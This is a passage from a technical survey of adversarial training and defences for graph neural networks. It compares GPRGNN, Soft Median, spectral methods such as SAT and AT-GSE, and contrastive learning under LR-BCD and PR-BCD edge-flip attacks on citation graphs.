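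An ordinary update needs one forward and one backward pass. Here each epoch needs about 41 of each: 20 for the attack on the training graph, 20 for the attack on the validation nodes and one for the update. The attack passes are also slower, because the model sends messages along the block's candidate pairs as well as the real edges. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, reran the loop with blocks of a million pairs, nearly 200 times the number of edges in Cora. On arXiv, the full 3,000 epochs would take a little over eight hours at about ten seconds each.

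Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, used a variant that needs less computation, adapted from "free" adversarial training in image recognition. It replays the same batch several times. Like FLAG, it uses every backward pass for both the perturbation and the parameters, but it updates the parameters after each pass instead of once at the end. As a result, the perturbation is always based on a slightly earlier version of the model.

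### Fixed and learnable neighbour weights

GPRGNN first runs an MLP on each node's features, which gives a matrix $H$ of class scores. It then spreads these scores through the graph:

$$f_\theta(G) = \text{softmax}\left( \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, \hat A^k H \right), \qquad H = \text{MLP}(X) .$$

The matrix $\hat A$ contains the GCN weights from the first section, $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$ for each pair of linked nodes $u$ and $v$ and for each node paired with itself. Multiplying by $\hat A$ once mixes each node's scores with those of its direct neighbours, and multiplying $k$ times mixes in the scores of nodes up to $k$ links away. Gosch and colleagues use $K = 10$ and train the eleven coefficients $\gamma_k$ together with the MLP.

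Fixing the coefficients gives more familiar models. With $\gamma = (1, 0, 0, \dots)$ the formula is an MLP, and with $\gamma = (0, 1, 0, \dots)$ it is the averaging step of one GCN layer. APPNP, another common GNN, uses $\gamma_k = 0.1 \times 0.9^k$ for $k$ below 10 and sets $\gamma_{10}$ to the remaining 0.35. Adversarial training can change how a GCN or an APPNP processes features, but it cannot change these coefficients. ChebNetII learns its coefficients, as GPRGNN does, but builds the sum from Chebyshev polynomials of the adjacency matrix instead of plain powers. The result can be rewritten as a sum of powers.

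The toy attack from the first section shows the effect of this freedom. The target has value 0.4, its neighbours have 0.2 and 0.3, and the attacker links it to a node with value −1.6. Suppose that the two original neighbours are also linked to each other, and that the attacker's node has two more neighbours with value −1.0. With plain means in place of $\hat A$, the target's value after one step is −0.175, as before. The second step averages the one-step values of the target and its three neighbours (−0.175, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.8), which gives −0.094.

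The second class-A node from the first section, with value −0.1 and two neighbours at 0.3, is not under attack. Suppose its neighbours are also linked to each other. The table compares four choices of weights for zero, one and two steps.

| Weights $\gamma_0, \gamma_1, \gamma_2$ | First node, clean | First node, attacked | Second node, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (MLP) | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
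| 0, 1, 0 (GCN layer) | 0.30 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.1, 0.09, 0.81 (APPNP with two steps) | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 (one possible learned choice) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Only the last row is positive throughout. The model has one coefficient for each number of steps, and the same $\gamma_1$ applies to every edge, so it cannot single out the fake link. Still, compared with the GCN layer, the learned weights cut the fake neighbour's share in the target's score from 25% to about 6%, and each genuine neighbour's share only from 25% to about 11%. The genuine neighbours keep more of their share because they are linked to each other, so two-step walks reach them by more routes.

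### Accuracy under attack

Gosch and colleagues averaged each result over three random splits, or over repeated runs for datasets that come with their own split. All the attacks were adaptive, meaning that they computed the edge flips against the model being tested. On Citeseer, an LR-BCD attack with a 25% budget lowered the accuracy of an ordinary GCN from 72.0% to 45.3%, while GPRGNN with self-training and adversarial training fell only from 73.7% to 70.1%. In a separate set of runs on Citeseer, the GCN scored 41.7% under attack and the adversarially trained GPRGNN 64.6%. Accuracy under attack therefore varied by several points between runs, but the gap between the models was similar.

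On Cora-ML, LR-BCD attacks with the same budget reduced accuracy to 48.5% for the GCN and 74.4% for the trained GPRGNN. Under PR-BCD, accuracy fell to 38.0% and 69.0%, respectively. The trained GPRGNN also had the highest certified accuracies, which are guarantees explained in a later section. All these attacks use gradients, but the evolutionary search of Akhondzadeh and colleagues often lowers accuracy more.

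The results are less consistent on graphs with mixed neighbourhoods. WikiCS is a network of Wikipedia articles about computer science. In the synthetic graphs, most links join nodes of different classes. Each cell gives the accuracy on the clean graph and then under a 25% attack. Training and testing used the same attack.

| Accuracy (%), clean / attacked | GCN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, adversarial training |
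|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCS, LR-BCD | 74.6 / 35.4 | 72.8 / 49.7 | 73.3 / 62.8 |
| WikiCS, PR-BCD | 75.1 / 30.2 | 72.8 / 50.0 | 73.2 / 54.1 |
| Squirrel, LR-BCD | 42.0 / 15.8 | 40.0 / 28.4 | 37.8 / 33.8 |
| Squirrel, PR-BCD | 41.9 / 6.9 | 40.4 / 15.3 | 38.4 / 28.9 |
| Synthetic, LR-BCD | 62.0 / 45.1 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 85.5 / 67.0 |
| Synthetic, PR-BCD | 62.0 / 47.1 | 85.9 / 55.6 | 85.5 / 60.9 |

On WikiCS, adversarial training adds 13 points to GPRGNN's accuracy under LR-BCD but only 4 under PR-BCD. On Squirrel, it lowers clean accuracy by about two points, and the gain of 5.4 points under LR-BCD is about the size of the standard errors. On the synthetic graphs, ordinary GPRGNN is about 24 points more accurate than the GCN when there is no attack. GPRGNN's learned coefficients can be negative, so it can treat a neighbour's class as evidence for the other class, which a single GCN averaging step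 cannot do.

The results on arXiv are much weaker. Training with LR-BCD at a 5% budget raised GPRGNN's accuracy under a 5% LR-BCD attack from 54.6% to 55.9%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 71.9% to 70.9%. Training with PR-BCD lowered its accuracy under a 10% PR-BCD attack from 50.3% to 44.4%. APPNP benefited more, improving from 48.4% to 54.0% under a 10% LR-BCD attack, although its neighbour weights are fixed. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the graph's different structure is responsible, since attacks with budgets of only 1% or 2% are already very effective on it. They also report that training with a 10% budget doubles the number of flips an attacker needs to push GPRGNN's accuracy below an MLP's. The method therefore runs on a graph of this size, but its benefit there is small and depends on the attack.

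### What each ingredient contributes

The accuracy gap between an ordinary GCN and a trained GPRGNN comes from the architecture, the pseudo-labels and the perturbed graphs, which the table adds one at a time. All figures are accuracies under a 25% attack, and the last two columns include self-training.

| Accuracy under attack (%) | GCN, ordinary | GPRGNN, ordinary | GPRGNN, self-training only | GPRGNN, trained on LR-BCD | GPRGNN, trained on PR-BCD |
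|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, LR-BCD | 45.3 | 50.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 | 68.5 |
| Citeseer, PR-BCD | 38.0 | 45.9 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| Cora, LR-BCD | 47.9 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Cora, PR-BCD | 44.1 | 52.0 | 60.8 | 60.9 | 66.3 |
| Cora-ML, LR-BCD | 48.5 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| Cora-ML, PR-BCD | 38.0 | 46.6 | 54.9 | 60.8 | 69.0 |
| PubMed, LR-BCD | 52.8 | 54.0 | 61.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
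| PubMed, PR-BCD | 39.3 | 42.7 | 50.8 | 59.9 | 68.8 |

On Cora-ML under LR-BCD, the untrained architecture accounts for 8.5 of the 25.9 points. Training accounts for the other 17.4, about half of which comes from self-training. When the training and test attacks match, adversarial training adds between 2.4 points (Cora, LR-BCD) and 18.0 points (PubMed, PR-BCD) over self-training. On Citeseer, self-training adds nearly twice as much as adversarial training, so comparing only the first column with the last two overstates the benefit of the perturbed graphs.

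The same subtraction gives −1.7 to +3.6 points for a GCN and +0.2 to +3.9 for APPNP. This is the best evidence that fixed neighbour weights limit adversarial training, because the pseudo-labels and attacks were the same for all the models.

Flexibility alone is not enough, however. GAT also learns its neighbour weights, and it gained 11 to 28 points from adversarial training, more than GPRGNN in most cases, but it started so low that it never caught up. ChebNetII did well on Citeseer, but after LR-BCD training on Cora its clean accuracy averaged only 73.2%. The standard error of its difference from the GCN was almost ten points, so training probably failed on at least one of the three splits.

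Foth and colleagues found a similar contrast in detecting fake news from trees of retweets, where the attacker inserts extra accounts into a tree. Adversarial training hardly helped a GCN. Graphormer, in which every node can draw on every other node, was among the most fragile models after ordinary training, but much more robust than the GCN when both were trained adversarially. Graphormer learns one number for each distance between nodes, much like GPRGNN's $\gamma_k$, and combines it with a weight that depends on the two nodes' features. Unlike GPRGNN, it can therefore discount one suspicious node without discounting every node at the same distance.

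### Comparison with Soft Median, and an independent rerun

Soft Median GDC, from Geisler and colleagues' work on robustness at scale, defends against attacks without adversarial training. It replaces the weighted mean over neighbours with a smooth version of the median, so that a neighbour with unusual features counts for less. On Citeseer under the 25% LR-BCD attack, its accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 70.1% for the adversarially trained GPRGNN. Under PR-BCD, its accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 64.3% for GPRGNN.

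This comparison isn't entirely fair, because Soft Median trained without pseudo-labels. GPRGNN with self-training alone was already ahead of Soft Median on the same tests, at 63.7% and 57.6%, and about equal to it on Cora-ML. Adversarial training still gives some improvement over self-training alone, but we can't tell from these experiments how Soft Median would have done with the same extra labels.

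Lee and Park reran the training loop on Cora with the same kind of inductive split. They searched over attack losses and block sizes for settings that worked well against an adversarially trained GPRGNN, so their attacks may be stronger.

| Accuracy on Cora (%), 25% budget | Clean | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, self-training only | 82.5 | 60.7 | 52.7 |
| GCN, trained on PR-BCD | 80.3 | 61.6 | 51.7 |
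| GPRGNN, self-training only | 81.1 | 60.2 | 51.8 |
| GPRGNN, trained on LR-BCD | 80.0 | 64.8 | 54.0 |
| GPRGNN, trained on PR-BCD | 79.5 | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Soft Median GDC | 77.4 | 64.1 | 60.0 |

The main pattern still holds, with adversarial training barely helping the GCN but adding up to nine points to GPRGNN's accuracy. However, the trained GPRGNN scores about five points lower than in the original experiments, and it loses one to two points of clean accuracy. Its lead over Soft Median under PR-BCD shrinks from 12 points to one, though its clean accuracy is still two points higher.

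### When the model learns to ignore the edges

If an attacker can rewire whole neighbourhoods, the links around many nodes carry no information about the class, so the best defence is to rely less on edges and more on each node's own features. Adversarial training with PR-BCD pushes GPRGNN in this direction. The shift is easy to observe because only eleven coefficients control how the model uses the graph.

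After PR-BCD training, $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ were large in all four citation networks, $\gamma_4$ was smaller, and the odd coefficients were close to zero. The even terms carry much of the node's own information, which travels to a neighbour and back in two steps. According to Gosch and colleagues, these coefficients closely resemble those that GPRGNN's inventors found on graphs whose links carry no information about the classes. After LR-BCD training, by contrast, the model kept using information from the neighbours.

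The same change is visible in the filter spectrum. One can split any set of scores on a graph into components, one for each eigenvalue $\mu$ of $\hat A$. The component for $\mu = 1$ varies smoothly along the edges, and components with low $\mu$ change sharply between neighbours. GPRGNN multiplies each component by

$$g(\mu) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, \mu^k .$$

An MLP has $g(\mu) = 1$ everywhere. A GCN's averaging step has $g(\mu) = \mu$, which keeps the smooth part and suppresses components near zero. This low-pass filter suits a network in which papers cite papers in their own field. A filter with the invented coefficients $\gamma_0 = 0.7$ and $\gamma_2 = -0.3$ does the opposite, multiplying the smoothest component by 0.4 and components near $\mu = 0$ by 0.7. On Citeseer, Cora and Cora-ML, PR-BCD training turned a low-pass filter into a high-pass one, which weakens what neighbours have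 in common. LR-BCD training kept the low-pass shape but let through a wider range of components.

The effect is clearest on Karate Club, a small network of friendships in a sports club. Gosch and colleagues drew each link with a width proportional to its entry in $T = \sum_k \gamma_k \hat A^k$, which measures the total influence of one node on another. The links almost vanished after adversarial training without local budgets but remained clearly visible after training with them.

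The collapse is only partial on the citation networks. The PR-BCD-trained GPRGNN on Cora-ML fell from 82.5% to 69.0% accuracy under the PR-BCD attack, whereas a model that ignored the edges would have lost nothing. Its clean accuracy also held up, probably in part because the pseudo-labels came from a GNN that did use the edges, so they passed some of the graph's information to the second model. Relying on coefficients for even steps does not guarantee robustness either. EvenNet, which omits odd steps by design, kept 51.7% accuracy in Lee and Park's PR-BCD test on Cora, only slightly more than ordinary GPRGNN's 49.4%.

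A modeller can check for the problem by inspecting $\gamma$ after training, or by deleting all the edges and measuring the drop in accuracy. If accuracy hardly drops, an MLP trained on the same pseudo-labels would be simpler and immune to edge flips.

### Training against one attack and facing the other

Gosch and colleagues conclude from Citeseer that a model is most robust to the attack it trained on. Their other datasets support this for PR-BCD but not for LR-BCD. Under PR-BCD, the GPRGNN trained on PR-BCD beat the one trained on LR-BCD on all four citation networks, by 3 to 9 points. Under LR-BCD, the LR-BCD-trained model did better on Citeseer and worse on Cora, Cora-ML and PubMed, each time by about two points, which is within the uncertainty of three splits. In Lee and Park's rerun, PR-BCD training also did better under LR-BCD, with 68.5% against 64.8% for LR-BCD training.

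This asymmetry makes sense because PR-BCD can produce every graph that LR-BCD can, so training on PR-BCD covers both attacks. Training on LR-BCD protects less well against an attacker who can concentrate flips on a few nodes, and on Cora it protected against PR-BCD about as well as self-training did (60.9% and 60.8%).

PR-BCD is the better training attack on these numbers alone, but because it has no local limits, it is more likely to change a node's true class. A model that has learned to ignore a node's neighbours still scores well in the test when this happens, but it cannot respond to genuine changes in the links. This may explain why clean accuracy on Cora was lower with PR-BCD training (79.9%) than with LR-BCD training (82.4%), although the difference was about one point or less on the other three networks. The choice depends mainly on whether the attacker in a given application could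 rewire a whole neighbourhood.

### One model for two jobs

Lee and Park argue that the loss of clean accuracy comes from asking one classifier to do two jobs. For a given perturbed graph, let $\lambda$ be the share of nodes with no changed edge within the model's reach. The training loss is then

$$\lambda \cdot (\text{mean loss on unaffected nodes}) + (1-\lambda) \cdot (\text{mean loss on affected nodes}) .$$

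The model learns from the unaffected nodes to classify clean neighbourhoods, and from the affected nodes to withstand attacks. A larger training budget lowers $\lambda$ and makes it more likely that some labels no longer fit. This would explain why modellers keep training budgets moderate, and why the resulting models fail under larger attacks. The split is less informative for GPRGNN, because its ten propagation steps reach most of a graph like Cora and leave hardly any node unaffected.

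Their alternative keeps an ordinary classifier and uses a second network, a purifier, to repair the graph first. The purifier is trained to recover the original links from randomly altered graphs. The alterations delete 20% of the edges and add new ones equal to 150% of the original number. At test time, the purifier adjusts the edge weights in up to five rounds. With an ordinary GPRGNN as the classifier, accuracy on Cora was 81.6% on the clean graph, 76.4% under the 25% LR-BCD attack and 70.6% under PR-BCD. No adversarially trained model in the comparison did as well under either attack, though an adversarially trained APPNP reached 82.4% on the clean graph.

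The attacks on the purifier were adaptive, but their gradients had to pass through every round of repair, which takes more memory as the number of candidate edges grows. On arXiv, Lee and Park could only reuse attacks computed on a plain GCN. Some of the purifier's lead may therefore come from being hard to attack with gradients.

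## Perturbing the graph's spectrum instead of single edges

Training on edge flips is slow because the attack has to search for whole edges, while feature noise takes little compute but prepares a model poorly for added edges. Two methods try to protect against added edges with less compute by making small continuous changes to the graph's spectrum, a list of numbers that summarises the whole pattern of links.

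### What singular values measure

One can write any adjacency matrix as a weighted sum of simple patterns:

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n \ge 0 .$$

Each pattern $u_i v_i^\top$ is an $n \times n$ table built from two lists of $n$ numbers, the singular vectors. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the pattern's weight. In an undirected graph, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues of $A$.

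The adjacency matrix of a graph made of two separate triangles, six nodes in all, has singular values 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1. The two patterns with weight 2 together identify the groups by giving 2/3 to every pair of nodes in the same triangle, including each node paired with itself, and 0 to every pair in different triangles. The other four patterns correct these values, raising the real edges to 1 and lowering the self-pairs to 0. The large singular values therefore correspond to the coarse grouping and the smaller ones to the detail.

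If an attacker links the two triangles with one edge, the singular values become 2.41, 1.73, 1.73, 1, 1, 0.41. The third value rises most. More generally, *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020) reports that links between communities can enlarge the singular values and raise the matrix's rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values. Liu and colleagues plotted the singular values of Cora and Citeseer under PR-BCD and LR-BCD attacks and found that a middle range of them shifted upwards.

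Some of that shift comes simply from adding edges. The squares of the singular values always add up to twice the number of edges (12 before the attack on the triangles and 14 after), so an attack that mostly adds edges has to raise some singular values, whether or not the edges do harm. Liu and colleagues' plots don't compare the attacks with an equal number of random additions. Some attacks also don't concentrate on the middle and lower values. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked SVD-GCN, a defence that keeps only the largest singular values, the attacks shifted to those values. Even on a plain GCN, some effective attacks changed the largest values.

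### Spectral Adversarial Training

Li and colleagues introduced the earlier of the two methods, Spectral Adversarial Training (SAT), in 2022. It works with the normalised matrix $\hat A$ and keeps only its $r$ largest eigenvalues:

$$\hat A \approx U_r \Lambda_r U_r^\top .$$

The columns of $U_r$ are the eigenvectors, and $\Lambda_r$ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal. The model receives a rank-$r$ approximation of the graph, with $r = 30$ for Cora and Citeseer and $r = 150$ for PubMed. At each update, SAT computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $U_r$ and $\Lambda_r$ and moves each a distance of 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss. It then adds two terms to the ordinary training loss, one for the perturbed eigenvectors and one for the perturbed eigenvalues, each with a weight of one half.

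Matrix perturbation theory justifies perturbing the spectrum. A small change $E$ to $\hat A$ shifts its $i$-th eigenvalue by about $u_i^\top E u_i$, so edge flips change the spectrum. But most small changes to $U_r$ and $\Lambda_r$ don't correspond to any set of edge flips.

After one decomposition at the start, SAT needs only one extra backward pass and two extra forward passes per update. The PR-BCD training loop in the previous section needs about 41 of each. On the smaller citation networks, SAT took slightly longer than randomly dropping edges and far less time than training on PGD edge flips.

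Li and colleagues also tested the low-rank approximation without the adversarial terms, which separates the two ingredients.

| Accuracy (%) | Cora, clean | Cora, Nettack | Cora, PGD | PubMed, clean | PubMed, Nettack | PubMed, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 86.6 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 85.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Low-rank approximation only | 78.3 | 66.5 | 56.1 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 69.6 |
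| SAT | 84.7 | 69.5 | 69.6 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 75.8 |

The approximation alone accounts for 61 of the 64 points gained on Cora under Nettack. The adversarial terms matter more under PGD, where they add 13.5 points, and they recover most of the clean accuracy lost through the approximation.

The low-rank step is the part of SAT least likely to withstand a better-informed attacker. Li and colleagues computed their attacks on an ordinary GCN, and such attacks often change the small components that SAT discards. When Mujkanovic and colleagues directly attacked SVD-GCN, which relies on the same step, it seemed even less robust than an undefended model. Their attacks linked nodes that already had many links, because those nodes dominate the largest components. SAT's scores of around 70% on Cora are weak evidence of how it would do against an attack of this kind.

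### Graph subspace energy

The second method, AT-GSE, aims at the middle of the spectrum. Its central quantity is the graph subspace energy (GSE), the sum of a chosen range of singular values:

$$\text{GSE}(A, \beta_1, \beta_2) = \sum_{i=k_1+1}^{k_2} \sigma_i(A), \qquad k_1 = \lfloor \beta_1 n \rfloor,\quad k_2 = \lfloor \beta_2 n \rfloor .$$

The fractions $\beta_1 < \beta_2$ set which singular values the sum includes. With $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, the sum includes all of them and equals the graph energy, an older measure. For the two triangles, the third and fourth singular values add up to 2 before the attack and 2.73 after it.

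Liu and colleagues add this energy to the usual min-max objective:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde A \in \mathcal{B}(A)} \Big\{ \mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}(\theta, \tilde A, X, Y) + \gamma\, \text{GSE}(\tilde A, \beta_1, \beta_2) \Big\} .$$

They call the new term a regulariser, but it doesn't contain $\theta$, so it puts no direct penalty on the model. It only steers the inner step towards graphs with high energy. The rest of the training loop works as it does with LR-BCD, and only the inner attack is different. It repeats two steps until a stopping condition holds:

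1. Take a gradient step on the entries of $\tilde A$ to raise the GNN's loss.
2. Decompose $\tilde A$ into its singular values and vectors. Keep the $k_1$ largest values, add a constant $\alpha$ to the values from $k_1 + 1$ to $k_2$, and drop the rest.

Step 2, the offset step, replaces the gradient of the energy term, so $\gamma$ never appears in the algorithm and $\alpha$ sets the strength instead. To guide the choice of $\alpha$, Liu and colleagues use an inequality stating that when $\Delta$ matrix entries change, the squared shifts in the singular values sum to at most $\Delta$. This suggests $\alpha \le \sqrt{\Delta / n}$. For 5% of Cora's edges, or 526 matrix entries, the limit is about 0.44.

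### Is the perturbed matrix still a graph?

The objective requires $\tilde A$ to lie in $\mathcal{B}(A)$, the set of graphs within the budget, but no step of the algorithm enforces this. In the triangle example, suppose the offset step keeps the first two singular values and adds 0.3 to the other four. Every real edge then has weight 1.1, and every node has a self-loop of weight −0.2. The two triangles remain unconnected, so the offset cannot by itself reproduce the kind of edge that motivated it, and any links between the triangles have to come from the gradient step.

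The limit on $\alpha$ doesn't solve the problem, because although every graph within the budget satisfies the inequality, other matrices can satisfy it too. Each repetition of step 2 also adds $\alpha$ again, so the total can exceed the limit after several inner steps.

Training inputs don't have to be valid graphs to be useful, and the test attacks do flip whole edges. But AT-GSE lacks the direct control that LR-BCD offers, because no setting of $\alpha$ limits changes to at most half the links at each node. Negative weights can also cause trouble in a GNN that takes the square root of each node's degree.

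An attack can use a spectral objective and still flip whole edges. The attack in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* (Lin, Blaser and Wang, 2021) changes the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian as much as possible by choosing whole flips within a budget, much as PGD does. One could similarly keep LR-BCD's projection and add the subspace energy to its attack loss, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

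### Two faster approximations

A full decomposition takes time that grows with the cube of the number of nodes and produces dense matrices, so Liu and colleagues offer two substitutes.

Randomised SVD multiplies $\tilde A$ by a random matrix with only $k_2 + 5$ columns. The product captures the strongest directions of $\tilde A$, and one or two further multiplications make them more accurate. The algorithm then restricts $\tilde A$ to those directions, decomposes the resulting much smaller matrix, and applies the usual offset.

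The Nyström method avoids the decomposition altogether. It draws $k_2$ nodes at random, takes their columns of $\tilde A$ as a matrix $C$, and takes the entries between the drawn nodes as a small matrix $C_0$. The perturbed graph is

$$\tilde A = \alpha\, C\, C_0^{\dagger}\, C^\top ,$$

where $C_0^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. Here $\alpha$ multiplies the whole matrix instead of shifting selected values. If the GNN then divides by node degrees as usual, much of that scaling cancels out. The perturbation may owe more to the roughness of the approximation. In a sample of 10% of Cora's nodes, for example, only about 50 of the 5,278 edges would join two sampled nodes.

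On a random graph of 1,000 nodes, an epoch took 3.9 seconds with the full decomposition, 0.1 with randomised SVD and 0.05 with Nyström. On PubMed, the full decomposition ran out of memory on a 40 GB graphics card, while the Nyström version fitted in memory.

Liu and colleagues argue that randomised SVD suits defence against local attacks such as LR-BCD, because it leaves the largest singular values alone. They argue that Nyström suits defence against global attacks such as PR-BCD, because it changes the large values too. With GPRGNN and a 25% budget, Nyström was 2 to 5 points better than randomised SVD under PR-BCD on Cora, Citeseer and Cora-ML. Under LR-BCD, randomised SVD led by about one point or less on Cora and Citeseer and trailed by almost three on Cora-ML.

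Even the first half of that pattern is doubtful. On Citeseer, the Nyström model kept 73.1% accuracy under PR-BCD but only 68.6% under the more restricted LR-BCD, so PR-BCD must have missed stronger perturbations. If we take the lower of the two scores for each model, randomised SVD is slightly ahead on both Citeseer and Cora.

### Results on Citeseer and their baselines

AT-GSE's most striking result comes from GPRGNN on Citeseer, without self-training.

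| Accuracy of GPRGNN on Citeseer (%) | Clean | LR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6 | 54.1 | 45.1 |
| Training on LR-BCD flips | 59.4 | 56.5 | 53.8 |
| AT-GSE | 72.9 | 71.5 | 67.9 |

AT-GSE leads LR-BCD training by 14 points under the 25% attack, but it already leads by 13.5 points on the clean graph. The attack lowers the two models' scores by almost the same amount, 5.6 points for LR-BCD training and about 5 for AT-GSE.

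The baselines are also suspiciously weak, since Gosch and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of about 74% for an ordinary GPRGNN on Citeseer, also without self-training. APPNP gives a fairer comparison because its clean accuracy was normal. Under the same attack, APPNP's accuracy was 57.8% with LR-BCD training and 65.2% with AT-GSE. The gap before the attack was only two points.

In further experiments by Liu and colleagues, presumably with self-training, the ordinary GPRGNN reached 74.4% on clean Citeseer. The table gives accuracy under LR-BCD with a 25% budget. Its last column shows Gosch and colleagues' original results for LR-BCD training. AT-GSE uses the full decomposition on the first three networks and Nyström on the other two.

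| Accuracy of GPRGNN under attack (%) | Ordinary training | LR-BCD training | AT-GSE | LR-BCD training, original runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 65.9 | 69.6 | 73.4 | 70.0 |
| Citeseer | 58.1 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| Cora-ML | 63.7 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 74.4 |
| PubMed | 63.6 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 74.7 |
| WikiCS | 53.1 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 62.8 |

The lead on Citeseer shrinks from 14 points to 5, and the original LR-BCD result matches AT-GSE. AT-GSE has a clear lead on Cora but no meaningful lead on the other three networks. The two sets of experiments use different splits, so gaps of a few points between the last two columns mean little.

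Liu and colleagues probably understate the uncertainty in their results. Without self-training, both adversarially trained GPRGNN models in the table had a standard deviation of zero in clean accuracy over ten runs, which suggests that the runs shared one data split. A tenth of Citeseer is about 211 papers, so one paper changes accuracy by about half a percentage point.

AT-GSE's advantage is more consistent on clean graphs, where it beat LR-BCD training by 1 to 5 points on all five networks. But its claimed 13-point gain over an ordinary GPRGNN on Citeseer depends on a baseline of 63.6%, a figure that also appears among the runs without self-training. The gain over the 74.4% baseline is two points.

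### Picking the highest-energy random graph

A simpler variant, RndGSE, generates random perturbed graphs within the budget and trains on the one with the highest energy. These graphs have whole edges, and finding them takes no edge gradients. Under the 25% LR-BCD attack, RndGSE raised GPRGNN's accuracy on Citeseer from 58.1% to 65.1%, about as much as LR-BCD training did. On Cora it reached 73.3%, almost the same as full AT-GSE. It helped less against small attacks. With a 5% budget on Citeseer, it added 3 points, while LR-BCD training added almost 8.

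Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that energy is a good indicator of robustness, but they report no model trained on randomly perturbed graphs without the selection step, so the benefit could come from the random changes alone.

### When to choose a spectral method

If the modeller can state how many links an attacker could change, LR-BCD training is the better default, because it trains on graphs that respect those limits. It also scales further. Gosch and colleagues ran it on the arXiv graph, which has 170,000 nodes, while the largest graph in the AT-GSE experiments was PubMed, with about 20,000.

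AT-GSE is worth trying on a small graph where clean accuracy matters most and the application suggests no clear perturbation budget. The modeller should compare it with a well-tuned LR-BCD model trained on the same pseudo-labels, and with a model trained on unselected random flips. SAT needs the least computation of these methods, but the modeller should attack the low-rank model directly before deploying it.

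## Training without labels on masked and rewired views

Most of the attacks described so far increase a classification loss, so they need labels or pseudo-labels. Graph contrastive learning needs neither, because its loss compares altered copies of a graph. A modeller can mask features and flip edges to increase this loss, then train on the result. This is useful when a graph has few labels or when the same node representations have to work for several tasks.

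### Two copies of one graph

GRACE, a standard contrastive method, makes two copies of the graph, called views, and drops some edges and features from each at random. A GNN called the encoder turns each view into a table of representations, with one row per node. Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the representations of node $i$ in the two views. The loss for that node is

$$\ell(u_i, v_i) = -\log \frac{e^{\theta(u_i, v_i)/\tau}}{e^{\theta(u_i, v_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{\theta(u_i, v_j)/\tau} + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{\theta(u_i, u_j)/\tau}} .$$

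Here $\theta$ is the cosine similarity of two representations after passing through a small MLP, and $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is small when a node resembles its own copy more than it resembles any other node in either view. The contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}(Z^1, Z^2)$ is the average over all nodes and both directions of comparison, where $Z^1$ and $Z^2$ are the two tables.

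In a graph of three nodes with $\tau = 0.5$, a node has a loss of 0.59 if its similarity is 0.9 to its own copy and 0.1 to each of the other two nodes in both views. If a change to one view lowers the node's similarity to its own copy to 0.3, the loss rises to 1.30. An attacker can therefore use this loss much like a classification loss.

After training the encoder without labels, the modeller freezes it and fits a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to the representations of the labelled nodes.

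GRACE's encoder learns representations that change little when edges and features go missing. This may not make it robust to attackers, who mostly add edges, because GRACE's random views only delete them. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods*, Guerranti, Yi and colleagues (2023) tested several contrastive methods with adaptive evasion attacks on 5% of the edges. GraphCL and GCA, like GRACE, compare randomly altered views, while Deep Graph Infomax (DGI) trains its encoder to tell the real graph from a corrupted one.

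| Accuracy (%), clean / attacked | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, trained on labels | 77.6 / 59.4 | 64.0 / 47.7 | 75.3 / 57.0 |
| GraphCL | 72.0 / 54.7 | 59.6 / 46.5 | 74.3 / 54.0 |
| GCA | 79.1 / 61.6 | 60.1 / 43.6 | 78.6 / 56.8 |
| DGI | 83.2 / 75.7 | 72.9 / 67.5 | 81.5 / 77.2 |

GraphCL and GCA lost about as much accuracy as the GCN. DGI lost far less, which Guerranti and colleagues tentatively attribute to its different training task. Its encoder also has only one layer, so a flip affects fewer nodes.

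They also tested AD-GCL, which trains a second network to drop the edges whose removal hurts the encoder most. On PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs, an attack cut AD-GCL's accuracy in classifying whole graphs from 73.7% to 26.3%, while a GCN's accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 68.0%. AD-GCL also lost more accuracy than the GCN on one of the other two datasets. Training on well-chosen edge deletions evidently does not protect a model against an attacker who can also add edges.

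### Adding an adversarial view

Two methods from 2022 brought edge additions into contrastive training. In *Unsupervised Adversarially Robust Representation Learning on Graphs*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how much information about a graph is lost from its representations under attack. Their method, later known as DGI-ADV, switches between ordinary DGI training and adversarial training, depending on how vulnerable the representations currently are. They reported an average improvement of 16.5% over existing methods across node classification, link prediction and community detection.

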